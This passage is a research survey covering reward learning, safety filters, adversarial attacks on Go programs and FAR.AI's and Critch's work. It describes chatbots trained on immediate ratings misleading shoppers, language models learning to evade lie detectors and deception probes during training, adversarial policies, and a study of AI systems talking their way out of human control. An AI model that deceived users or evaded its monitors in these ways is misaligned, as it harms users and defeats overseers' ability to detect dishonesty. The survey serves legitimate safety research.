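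Liang and colleagues measure the customer's true utility by what she buys. Buying nothing scores 0, buying something that fails her requirement scores −1, and buying something suitable scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. In simulation, training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings raised its average rating to 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Training with hindsight gave a lower rating, 0.41, and a utility of 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model served as the world model instead of a much larger one.

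They then recruited 200 people online and assigned each one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on hindsight, both built on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and chose whether to keep it, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Immediate ratings | Hindsight |
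|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Developers might miss the problem because customers were about equally happy with both chatbots before they knew the outcome, as the first row shows. The negative score in the third row means that customers of the first chatbot would have done better on average by buying nothing. Training on shopping alone also affected other tasks. On TrustLLM, a set of tests of trustworthiness, average accuracy on questions about false or invented content was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

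The difference in utility is large and very unlikely to be chance, but the study covers only ten scenarios, with chatbot replies written in advance, so it is less informative about other products than its 200 participants would suggest. A language model also supplied all the ratings used in training, so the experiment compares two kinds of simulated feedback and then tests the results on people. Human raters might be easier or harder to mislead than the model. Outcomes in a shop are also quick and easy to check, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

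Their formal account gives the human a hidden preference θᴴ, as in the assistance game. But the training method doesn't maintain a range of possible preferences, and uncertainty about them doesn't prompt the chatbot to ask questions. The work addresses a shared problem by improving the evidence about what people want, and leaves the rest of RLHF unchanged.

### Filters that override unsafe actions

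Much of the laboratory's research concerns safety filters. A safety filter monitors the actions that a person or a program is about to take and changes any that would lead to disaster. The designer begins by listing failures, such as a racing car leaving the track or touching another car. A function g(x) measures the margin in state x, with a negative value meaning failure. The filter then needs to know whether the driver can still avoid failure, which it gets from a second function:

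V(x) = min{ g(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u)) }

Here u is an action and f(x, u) is the state it leads to. V is the smallest margin the car will ever have if someone drives it as safely as possible from now on. For example, a car traveling at 50 meters per second that can slow by 10 meters per second every second needs 125 meters to stop. With a wall 150 meters ahead, V is 25 meters. With a wall 100 meters ahead, V is already negative, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet, because it can no longer stop in time.

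A conventional filter leaves the driver alone until V reaches zero and then takes over. This gives her the most freedom, but the takeover can feel like a sudden wrench of the wheel. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a gentler filter. It limits how much the margin can shrink at each step, for instance by no more than a fifth of its current value, and picks the permitted action closest to the driver's own. It therefore steps in earlier but changes less. The filter learns its safety function through trial and error in a racing simulator, without a model of the car's physics. Lazarski is a co-author.

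Oh and colleagues tested the new filter with 83 people in a driving simulator. They found that drivers were safer and more satisfied with the filter than with no assistance, and felt no less comfortable or in control. Compared with a conventional filter, the new one improved control, comfort and satisfaction and was at least as robust.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Hu and Fisac, 2025) proves that such protection need not reduce performance, as people often assume it does. If the filter is permissive enough, a system that trains and operates behind it will eventually do as well as the best safe policy. Intuitively, a filter that blocks only the actions that make failure unavoidable leaves every action a safe policy would use. The result concerns the long run, so it doesn't guarantee that training will be as fast as it would be without the filter.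 It also compares the system only with policies that avoid the listed failures, so it can't show that the list was a good one.

### A constraint or an uncertain goal?

In the off-switch game, the robot is safe because it is uncertain about its objective and the human knows that objective better. A filter nearly reverses this, because the designer is certain that some outcomes are unacceptable and the machine overrides the human when she is about to cause one. The racing filter has no explicit model of the driver's intentions, so it does not account for the possibility that she wants to leave the track, for example because her engine is on fire. An assistance-game robot could treat her steering as evidence that she wanted to get off, whereas the filter would guide her back.

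The two approaches also make nearly opposite assumptions about people. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that a system should be able to stay safe whatever the human does. Control engineers usually calculate whether it can by imagining an adversary who is trying to cause a failure, while the human in an assistance game has the same reward as the robot. According to *Jaime Fernandez Fisac*, CHAI's profile of its former student, he believes the safest robots will be those that win their users' cooperation instead of guarding against their indifference. His signaling robots fit that belief much better than a filter designed for the worst case does.

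Bajcsy and Fisac propose combining the two by distinguishing human values from human needs. Values go into the objective, which a system can learn and remain unsure about, while needs are constraints it must always satisfy. This division is reasonable when everyone agrees about the constraint. A robot in an assistance game would also avoid crashes if every goal it considers possible treats a crash as a disaster, but a filter produces the same behavior with less computation and a stronger guarantee.

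The list of needs is hard to write. In one of Bajcsy and Fisac's examples, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. If it tells her to use any bowl, she may later put a metal one in the microwave. The chatbot should specify a microwave-safe bowl at the start, but to do that it must have been told, or have learned, that metal in a microwave is dangerous. A filter guarantees safety only against the dangers on its list, and Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that people can't list all such constraints by hand. This is the same problem as Alice's lava, except that the omission is in the list of failures instead of the reward function.

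Filters handle uncertainty about physics and about what people will do next, so the racing filter and the theorem about permissive filters address a different problem from the assistance game. *Human-AI Safety* comes closer because it deals with how a system might learn constraints that nobody has written down, though it proposes a research program rather than a solution.

Bajcsy, whose Intent Lab is at Carnegie Mellon, has moved in a similar direction, at least in her work with Fisac. As a student at Berkeley, she studied how robots can learn objectives from people who physically correct them. Her later work with his group includes *Deception Game*, which his students presented at a robotics conference in November 2023, and the paper on needs and values. In that paper, Bajcsy and Fisac point out that planning for every possible human action makes robots too cautious, and propose using generative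 models trained on human behavior to narrow the range. Such a model would predict what people might do, so that a filter could ignore other actions. An assistance game would use the same kind of model to infer what people want.

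## Finding failures in trained systems: FAR.AI

FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Adam Gleave runs, is best known for beating Go programs that are far stronger than any human player. That research grew out of his doctorate at Berkeley, where he studied reward learning and adversarial robustness. In reward learning, which is close to the assistance game, a system infers from people what it should aim for. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps performing when someone searches for inputs that make it fail. FAR.AI has mostly continued the work on robustness. This work arguably still serves the assistance game, because a system that learns its objective from people needs that objective to withstand attack, but most of FAR.AI's recent research doesn't depend on the game.

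### The distance between two reward functions

Training a system on a learned reward function and watching what it does may not reveal errors in that function. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward function ranks them A, C, B. A system trained on it goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the system goes to C, the user's last choice.

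Their measure, EPIC, treats two reward functions as equivalent if, for every move from state s to state s′ by action a,

R₂(s, a, s′) = λ · R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The positive number λ only changes the scale. Φ gives each state a bonus, which the system gains on entering the state and loses on leaving. Over a long run, the bonuses cancel except for that of the starting state, which the system can't influence, so the best behavior stays the same.

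EPIC removes these bonuses by converting each reward function to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, which ignores scale, and turns it into a distance:

D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

Equivalent reward functions have a distance of 0, and exactly opposite ones have a distance of 1. In the example with three states, suppose the user's values for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the learned values are 2, 0 and 1, and the reward depends only on the state the system enters. If all states are equally likely, the standard form just subtracts the average from each value, leaving 1, 0, −1 for the user and 1, −1, 0 for the system. Their correlation is 0.5, so the distance is also 0.5. Both sets of values rank A highest, so watching the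 system walk to A would not have revealed the difference.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the damage from optimizing the wrong reward function, even in an environment that behaves differently from the one used for training:

loss ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K is at least 1 and grows when the comparison gives little weight to moves that the trained systems will make. The guarantee is useful only when the distance D is small. For example, if the true reward is always +1 or −1, no system can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so the theorem improves on that limit only if D is below 1/(8K), which is at most 0.125.

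They also tested EPIC in a simulated maze, where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. Several algorithms learned a reward from data produced by a program that knew the true reward. The table gives each learned reward's distance from the true reward and the score of a system trained on it. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward function | Distance, random exploration | Distance, random and expert exploration | Score in the same maze | Score with the wall moved |
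|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical ratings | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

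For the learned rewards, a short distance predicted a good score, even after the wall moved. The researchers designed another reward function, Mirage, to defeat the measure. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, so Mirage looks more accurate than either of the good learned rewards, yet a system trained on it does about as badly as the worst. Adding an expert's movements to the comparison exposes the problem, because the expert gets around the wall and the random moves then stray from the goal.

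Later papers found further limits to EPIC. *STARC* (2023), which Joar Skalse wrote with Gleave and four others, proves that EPIC does not bound the loss as a share of the available reward, the figure a developer would most like to know. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that computing EPIC exactly requires every possible move, which is feasible only in small environments, so larger ones need approximations.

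EPIC addresses a problem that the assistance game also addresses, but it does not formally use the game. No human acts to inform a robot, and developers apply EPIC to a finished reward function, so it does not help a robot decide when to ask a human.

### Uncertainty in reward models

The robot in the off-switch game depends on a good estimate of its own uncertainty, which a typical RLHF reward model doesn't provide. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tried a simple way to add such an estimate. Gleave did the work as an intern at DeepMind.

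The researchers made several copies of a language model, gave each a new random final layer, and trained each on a different random half of the same human judgments. The judgments compared pairs of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. The researchers treated disagreement among the copies about a pair as uncertainty.

The researchers first tested whether this uncertainty could save human effort. If the models have most to learn where they disagree, asking people about those pairs should improve them faster than asking about random pairs. The researchers let each method choose 4,096 comparisons from more than 92,000, but none of the methods did significantly better than random choice.

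To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human raters with a model trained on all the data. They could look up this model's preferences, so they could compare the copies' disagreement on each pair with the actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three copies and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13 percent of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too similar because they had all started from the same language model.

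The models' average prediction was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched how often people preferred each summary. This is of limited help in an assistance game, because a probability of 60 percent might mean that people really disagree about the summaries, or that the models have seen too few examples like them. Asking another question helps mainly in the second case. If a robot's uncertainty has little to do with its errors, it will ask about preferences it already predicts correctly and act confidently when its predictions are wrong.

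This result is for one task and models of at most about 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, cites more recent work suggesting that uncertainty estimates can reduce labeling costs and make reward models harder to exploit, but it says that most reward models still give single estimates. In its own comparison of methods, model size and initialization affected the results most, which at least fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion about the shared starting point.

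### Opponents that win by falling over

Gleave's other doctoral subject, unrelated to what people want, was how an attacker can make a trained system fail. Researchers already knew that small changes to an image could make a classifier fail, but an attacker usually can't edit a system's input directly. A pedestrian, for example, can step in front of a self-driving car but can't alter the pixels in its camera. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker's movements alone could defeat a system.

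Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by having them play games against each other. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line while a blocker tries to stop it. Gleave's team froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker by trial and error, rewarding it only for winning. The new blocker needed less than 3 percent as much training as the runner had received.

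The new blocker lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. It won 86 percent of its games, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker. To check whether the runner was simply tripping over it, the researchers gave the runner a fixed, false reading of its opponent's position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against a runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
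| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but became almost unbeatable against the adversary, so the adversary must have been winning because of what the runner saw. Strange behavior alone doesn't explain the adversary's wins, since blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1 percent of the time.

Training the runner further against the adversary protected it from that opponent. But when the researchers repeated the attack, they found another adversary that beat the runner, this time by physically getting in its way.

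### From incubator to security organization

Gleave's CV dates FAR.AI from January 2022, but *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), an end-of-year report, gives July 2022 as its start. The earlier date may be when he began setting it up. He describes FAR.AI as "an alignment research non-profit working to incubate and accelerate new alignment research agendas" in *Adam Gleave*, an undated profile for the Foresight Institute.

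In a December 2023 report, FAR.AI called itself "an AI safety research incubator and accelerator". It had 12 full-time staff and had produced 13 papers. It contrasted itself with laboratories that commit to a single research direction, and divided its own work into robustness, value alignment and model evaluation. Under value alignment, it asked, "How can we learn reliable reward functions from human data?" Much of Gleave's doctoral work had addressed the same question.

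By August 2026 FAR.AI was describing itself as "an AI security research and adoption non-profit". It now puts much more emphasis on getting safety measures adopted, partly by testing models before release and advising developers and governments. The change from "alignment" to "security" also suggests a shift in the main threat, from a system that pursues the wrong objective to people who attack or misuse it. Since 2023 FAR.AI has published many studies of attacks on language models' safeguards, and most of them found safeguards that a determined attacker could defeat.

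The papers show the same shift as the new slogan, though the shift in the papers began earlier. The slogan alone is weak evidence about research, since it could just be a way to attract different funders.

### How an adversary learned to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned mainly by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues chose it for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since it was far better than any human and had trained against opponents trying to beat it.

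The researchers froze KataGo and trained a new program, the adversary, against it, starting from a network with random weights. The adversary learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not inspect its weights. They began with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

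The first successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Trained with 0.13 percent of KataGo's computing budget, it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing whenever a pass could affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

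Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a different strategy. The "cyclic" adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

Searching further ahead helped KataGo only a little. The table gives the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of future positions the program examines before each move.

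| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, it takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so they show that the attack still works against heavy search but don't measure precisely how much the search weakens it.

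Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human amateurs beat the adversary because it had practiced against only one kind of opponent and learned to set up positions that KataGo misjudges. The moves that create these positions are poor against anyone who sees the trap, and an amateur notices that the ring is in danger and saves it. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that they found a specific weakness in KataGo rather than building a better Go player with less computing power.

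The adversary won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People could adapt its strategy much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, playing without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, and he also beat Leela Zero. The weakness is therefore common to several programs, even though the adversary's exact moves worked well only against KataGo.

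### Defended versions

In December 2022, after an early version of the paper appeared, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version, even when that version used only 32 visits. After the researchers trained it further, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47 percent of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

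In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this up at FAR.AI. They wanted a program that avoids blunders a human would not make and that an attacker can't beat with little computation. They tested three defenses, including KataGo's practice positions and their own version of an arms race, in which the attacker and the defender took turns training against each other over nine rounds.

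| Defense | New attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

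In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The attack took 6 percent as much computing power as KataGo's training. The separately trained attacker in the last row took less than 5 percent as much as the defender, even though the defender had by then learned to beat nearly every earlier attack.

For the remaining defense, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which is built around local patterns, with a vision transformer. This required training the first professional-level Go program of that kind. Ring attacks beat it too, so the type of network is probably not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect training by self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to judge positions that those copies don't create.

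The defenses stopped known attacks, and new attacks required more computation when the defender searched further ahead. But programs trained on many examples of the ring trick still fell for variations of it, even though a human can explain the trick to a beginner in a few minutes. The programs seem to have learned particular rings rather than the general idea.

FAR.AI's page on its chief executive, *Adam Gleave*, lists no Go research after the June 2024 study, which found no defense that survives a new attacker. KataGo's developer was still adding positions from new attacks to its training in early 2024, and later versions may well be harder to beat.

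### Training against a lie detector

FAR.AI's research on deception is closer to Gleave's earlier work on rewards. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) starts from the problem that in RLHF, a rater who doesn't notice a lie may reward it. Researchers can train detectors to spot many lies from a language model's internal signals. A model trained with such a detector may become honest, or it may learn to lie in ways the detector misses.

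The researchers built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened with its content recommendations. The background says the app recently recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer admits this, and the deceptive one denies it.

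The researchers trained the detector on 5 percent of the examples, using correct labels. For the rest, they simulated human raters with a formula that scored a truthful answer 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on the resulting preferences and measured how often it lied on new questions.

Under these values, if the detector catches a share t of lies told at random, the average lie earns 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t. Telling the truth earns 1, so lying at random earns more only when t is below one-third. If a model keeps lying when t is higher, it must have found lies that the detector tends to miss.

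This happened with GRPO, a training method in which the model generates its own answers and learns from their scores. It happened much less with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model learns from a fixed set of answers instead of generating its own.

| Training method | Lies the detector catches during training | Deceptive answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
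| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, the rate of deception jumped to more than 85 percent once the detector caught fewer than about three-quarters of lies. Under DPO it rose gradually and stayed below 25 percent for realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. In GRPO the model tries several answers to the same question and can learn which lies score well, while DPO uses one fixed pair of answers per question, which makes it much harder for the model to learn what fools the detector.

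The size of the penalty for moving away from the original model also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong penalty kept the model honest, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90 percent of answers. With the weakest penalty, nearly every answer began with the same odd, cautious phrase, which had apparently become a way to evade the detector. With a detector that caught about 91 percent of lies, the size of the penalty made much less difference.

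These results come from one dataset, using a formula in place of human raters and a model that its developer had already trained to be honest. The exact thresholds will probably differ in other settings. Larger models might also need fewer examples to learn to evade a detector, although detectors tend to work better on larger models.

FAR.AI has since tested some of this. *News*, its list of announcements, summarizes a June 2026 study of Llama and Qwen models in which undetected deception fell with model size if the detector had learned from data like that used in training. According to *Adam Gleave*, the study *The Obfuscation Atlas* (February 2026) trained models to write code while penalizing signs of deception found by a detector. Some models' internal signals changed in ways that evaded the detector, and others wrote deceptive text with justifications that got past it. Combining the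 detector's penalty with a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model suppressed both behaviors.

*Concept Influence* (2026) presents a way to identify which training examples cause an unwanted behavior. It is designed to find examples that affect a direction in the model's internal signals that corresponds to a concept, whereas the usual method is designed to find those that most affected one particular output. FAR.AI reports that simple approximations did at least as well as the standard method and ran more than 20 times faster, but became less accurate when the data changed substantially.

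The lie-detector studies address the shared problem of training on judgments that don't match what people want. They don't use the assistance game, since the model has no uncertainty about its objective and never asks a question. *Concept Influence* addresses a different problem. A developer could use it to trace any behavior that corresponds to a concept, whether or not anyone's goals are uncertain.

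### Does learning what people want require robustness?

FAR.AI linked its two subjects in a March 2023 post, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. As summarized on *Adam Gleave*, the post says that every current machine learning system is vulnerable to attack and that this creates serious problems for existing alignment proposals. For systems that learn a reward from people, the argument needs four premises:

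1. Nobody can write down everything that people want, so a system has to learn a reward model from them.
2. Training searches for behavior that gets the highest possible score from that reward model.
3. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary inputs still has errors that such a search can find.
4. Nothing else in the training process reliably stops the system from exploiting those errors.

If all four are true, training has the same effect as an attack even though nobody intends harm, and a system can't learn what people want unless its reward model is robust.

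The assistance game also starts from the need to learn the reward. The next two premises have direct evidence, since Gleave and Irving cite an earlier language model that learned to produce gibberish that its reward model rated highly. Mirage, the reward function with one misleading spot, shows the same thing on a small scale. It is almost perfectly accurate in the places a random test would visit, but training leads the system to the one place where the function is wrong. The Go results are only an analogy, because a Go program is not a reward model, but they show that errors of this kind can survive in a system that is far better than people at its task.

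The last premise is the most doubtful, because developers already penalize a system for moving far from the original model, and a strong penalty worked in the lie-detector study. Gleave and Irving object that the penalty can limit performance, especially on tasks unlike those in the model's original training. Cundy and Gleave add that developers use ever weaker penalties when they train reasoning models. If that continues, the premise will become easier to defend.

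An assistance game offers another protection, because the system considers a range of possible rewards and can ask the user about them. A robot that was unsure about the reward at Mirage's remote spot might check with its user before going there. In an ideal game, where the range includes the true reward and the robot updates its beliefs perfectly, there would be no faulty reward model to attack. A real system would have to estimate its uncertainty with a learned model, and the estimates that Gleave and Irving tested were only weakly related to the actual errors. The argument therefore applies to practical assistance games if their uncertainty estimates fail in the same places as their reward estimates. That is plausible but not yet settled, because *RewardUQ* cites some more encouraging studies.

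FAR.AI's current work relies only partly on this argument. The lie-detector studies depend on it directly, because the training process can exploit the detector as well as the reward model. The Go papers have a broader motivation. Wang and colleagues warn of similar failures in self-driving cars and automated trading, which would matter even if the designers had specified the objective perfectly. The research on safeguards would be just as necessary if people could write down everything they wanted, because the attacker is a user and the developer already knows which requests the model should refuse.

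Methods for defending a Go program or a chatbot may later help to defend reward models, but the defenses in Go did not even carry over from one ring attack to the next.

### The papers by year

*Adam Gleave* lists 24 publications from September 2022 to February 2026. None of them is a formal use of the assistance game.

| Year | Shared problem | Different problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 2 |
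| 2024 | 2 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 | 9 |
| 2026, to February | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 19 |

The five papers on a shared problem are a software package for reward and imitation learning, STARC, a study of whether language models represent human wellbeing, the first lie-detector study, and *The Obfuscation Atlas*. The wellbeing study is the least certain fit, because it examines what models have learned about a human value but doesn't try to train them on it. FAR.AI's own labels divide the papers similarly, with 11 of the 24 under robustness and five under alignment.

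The list covers only papers that Gleave co-wrote, and it leaves out much of what he published in 2022, when he was finishing his doctorate and starting FAR.AI. His CV has eight workshop papers and technical reports from that year. Six, including *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, are about reward functions or how to infer them. The other two are about training agents in games and making them harder to exploit.

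Gleave was therefore still working mainly on rewards when he founded FAR.AI, and the balance changed over the next two years. He had already worked on robustness too, through the 2019 work on adversarial policies. FAR.AI's announcements from the summer of 2026 include both kinds of work. In June it published the larger lie-detector study, in July a comparison of the safeguards on four leading models, and in September a study of whether AI systems could talk their way out of human control.

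## Many people and many AI systems: Critch's research and Encultured AI

An assistance game has one human and one AI system. Andrew Critch argues that even a complete solution to it would leave humanity in danger, because many people and organizations will own AI systems, and those systems will have to interact. He was already studying part of this problem in 2017, in his first year as a full-time researcher at CHAI. The company he now runs, Encultured AI, has moved further from CHAI's research and offers AI-assisted healthcare.

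### Two owners and one machine

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked how a machine should act for two owners who want different things and disagree about the facts. A couple might share a household robot, for example, or two countries might share a powerful AI system. If the countries can't agree on how a shared system should behave, each may rush to build its own, which leaves less time to make either one safe. Critch and Russell (2017) wrote in *Servant of Many Masters*, a shorter account of the same result, that Critch's main motive was to prevent such a race.

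The standard answer comes from the economist John Harsanyi. The machine gives each owner a fixed weight and maximizes the weighted sum of their utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would improve one owner's prospects without harming the other's, where each owner judges by their own beliefs. If the owners hold the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of this kind.

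Critch proved that fixed weights don't always work when the owners' beliefs differ. The weights have to change as evidence arrives:

weight of owner j after t observations ∝ wⱼ · Pⱼ(o₁, …, oₜ)

Here wⱼ is the owner's starting weight, and Pⱼ is the probability of the machine's later observations under the owner's original beliefs, given the machine's actions. At each step the machine picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities, each calculated using that owner's own beliefs. The formula has the same form as the Bayesian update in CIRL, but it changes how much each person's wishes count rather than the robot's belief about what one person wants.

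Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. Alice thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.9, and Bob thinks it is 0.3.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to rain | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Starting weight × probability of rain | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Weight after rain | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weight after a dry day | 0.125 | 0.875 |

If it rains, the machine divides 0.45 and 0.15 by their total, 0.60, which gives Alice a weight of 0.75 and Bob a weight of 0.25.

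Both have a reason to accept this in advance. Alice expects her weight to average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69. Bob expects his to average 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875, which is also about 0.69. Each expects to end up with more than half of the influence, which is possible only because they disagree about the weather.

In Critch's example, a machine divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20, and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the machine, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If they bet the whole cake on who is right about the color, each expects 27. A machine that gives them fixed, equal weights would never carry out this bet, because a whole cake for one person adds 15 to its weighted sum and a split adds 20. Critch shows that every other fixed weighting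 also leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet does.

Alice and Bob could make the same bet on the weather. After rain, Alice's weight is 0.75, so giving her the whole cake adds 22.5 to the weighted sum, and she gets all of it, while Bob gets all of it after a dry day. Alice expects 27 from this arrangement and Bob expects 21, so both prefer it to splitting the cake.

The bet may still seem unfair, because if it rains Bob gets no cake, even though he wants it as much as before and was wrong only about the weather. It also can't offer both owners a gain under any single estimate of the odds. If the true chance of rain is p, Alice can expect 30p and Bob 30(1 − p). These can't both exceed 20, because p would have to be above two-thirds and below one-third. The bet is efficient by the owners' own beliefs, but they can both favor it only if at least one of them is wrong about the odds.

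The effect also compounds. If Alice and Bob each repeat their forecasts every day, each rainy day triples the ratio of her weight to his. After five consecutive rainy days, she has 99.6 percent of the weight. Over a long period, the better forecaster could gain nearly all the influence over a shared machine, leaving someone with poor information little say in a system meant to serve them. Critch calls the result "a little counterintuitive", but Pareto-optimality requires it, because fixed weights would rule out a bet that both owners would have wanted to make.

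Critch doesn't treat Pareto-optimality as sufficient, and a designer could reasonably decide that it is the wrong target. A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is also Pareto-optimal, so each owner would need to get at least as much as they could by walking away. The theorem assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Bob might change his forecast if he learned that Alice had seen a weather map, and Critch suggests that an owner might trade some influence for such information. Owners could also gain by misreporting what they believe or want.

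Negotiable reinforcement learning keeps none of the assistance game's four commitments. The machine already knows what both owners want, and they choose its policy in advance, so they have no reason to teach it and it has no uncertainty to make it defer to them. It also serves two principals instead of one. The work therefore counts as a different problem, although Critch meant it to be combined with the assistance game eventually and names CIRL as a way to learn the owners' utilities.

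### From two owners to a whole society

Critch wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) with David Krueger, who was then at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. They widened the question to any number of people and AI systems. They went through 29 directions of AI research and asked how each might help prevent human extinction and what harm it might do.

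Critch and Krueger's central concept is prepotent AI. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a reader's digest of their agenda, defines a system as prepotent if its development would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and humanity could not stop it. Critch and Krueger stress that a system could threaten human survival without matching people at every kind of thinking.

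Critch and Krueger sort the 29 research directions by how many people hand over a task and how many AI systems carry it out. Twelve concern one person and one system. One of these is preference learning, the field closest to the assistance game. Four concern many people and many systems, and the remaining 13 concern either one person and many systems or many people and one system. Critch and Krueger don't rank the directions or claim that extinction is likely.

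In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), Critch gave ten established research fields scores out of 10, which he described as entirely subjective. The table includes six of the fields.

| Research area | Simplest setting | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | One person, one system | 1 | 1 |
| Human-robot interaction | One person, one system | 6 | 4 |
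| Interpretability | One person, one system | 8 | 6 |
| Fairness | Many people, one system | 6 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | Many people, one system | 7 | 5 |
| Accountability | Many people, many systems | 8 | 7 |

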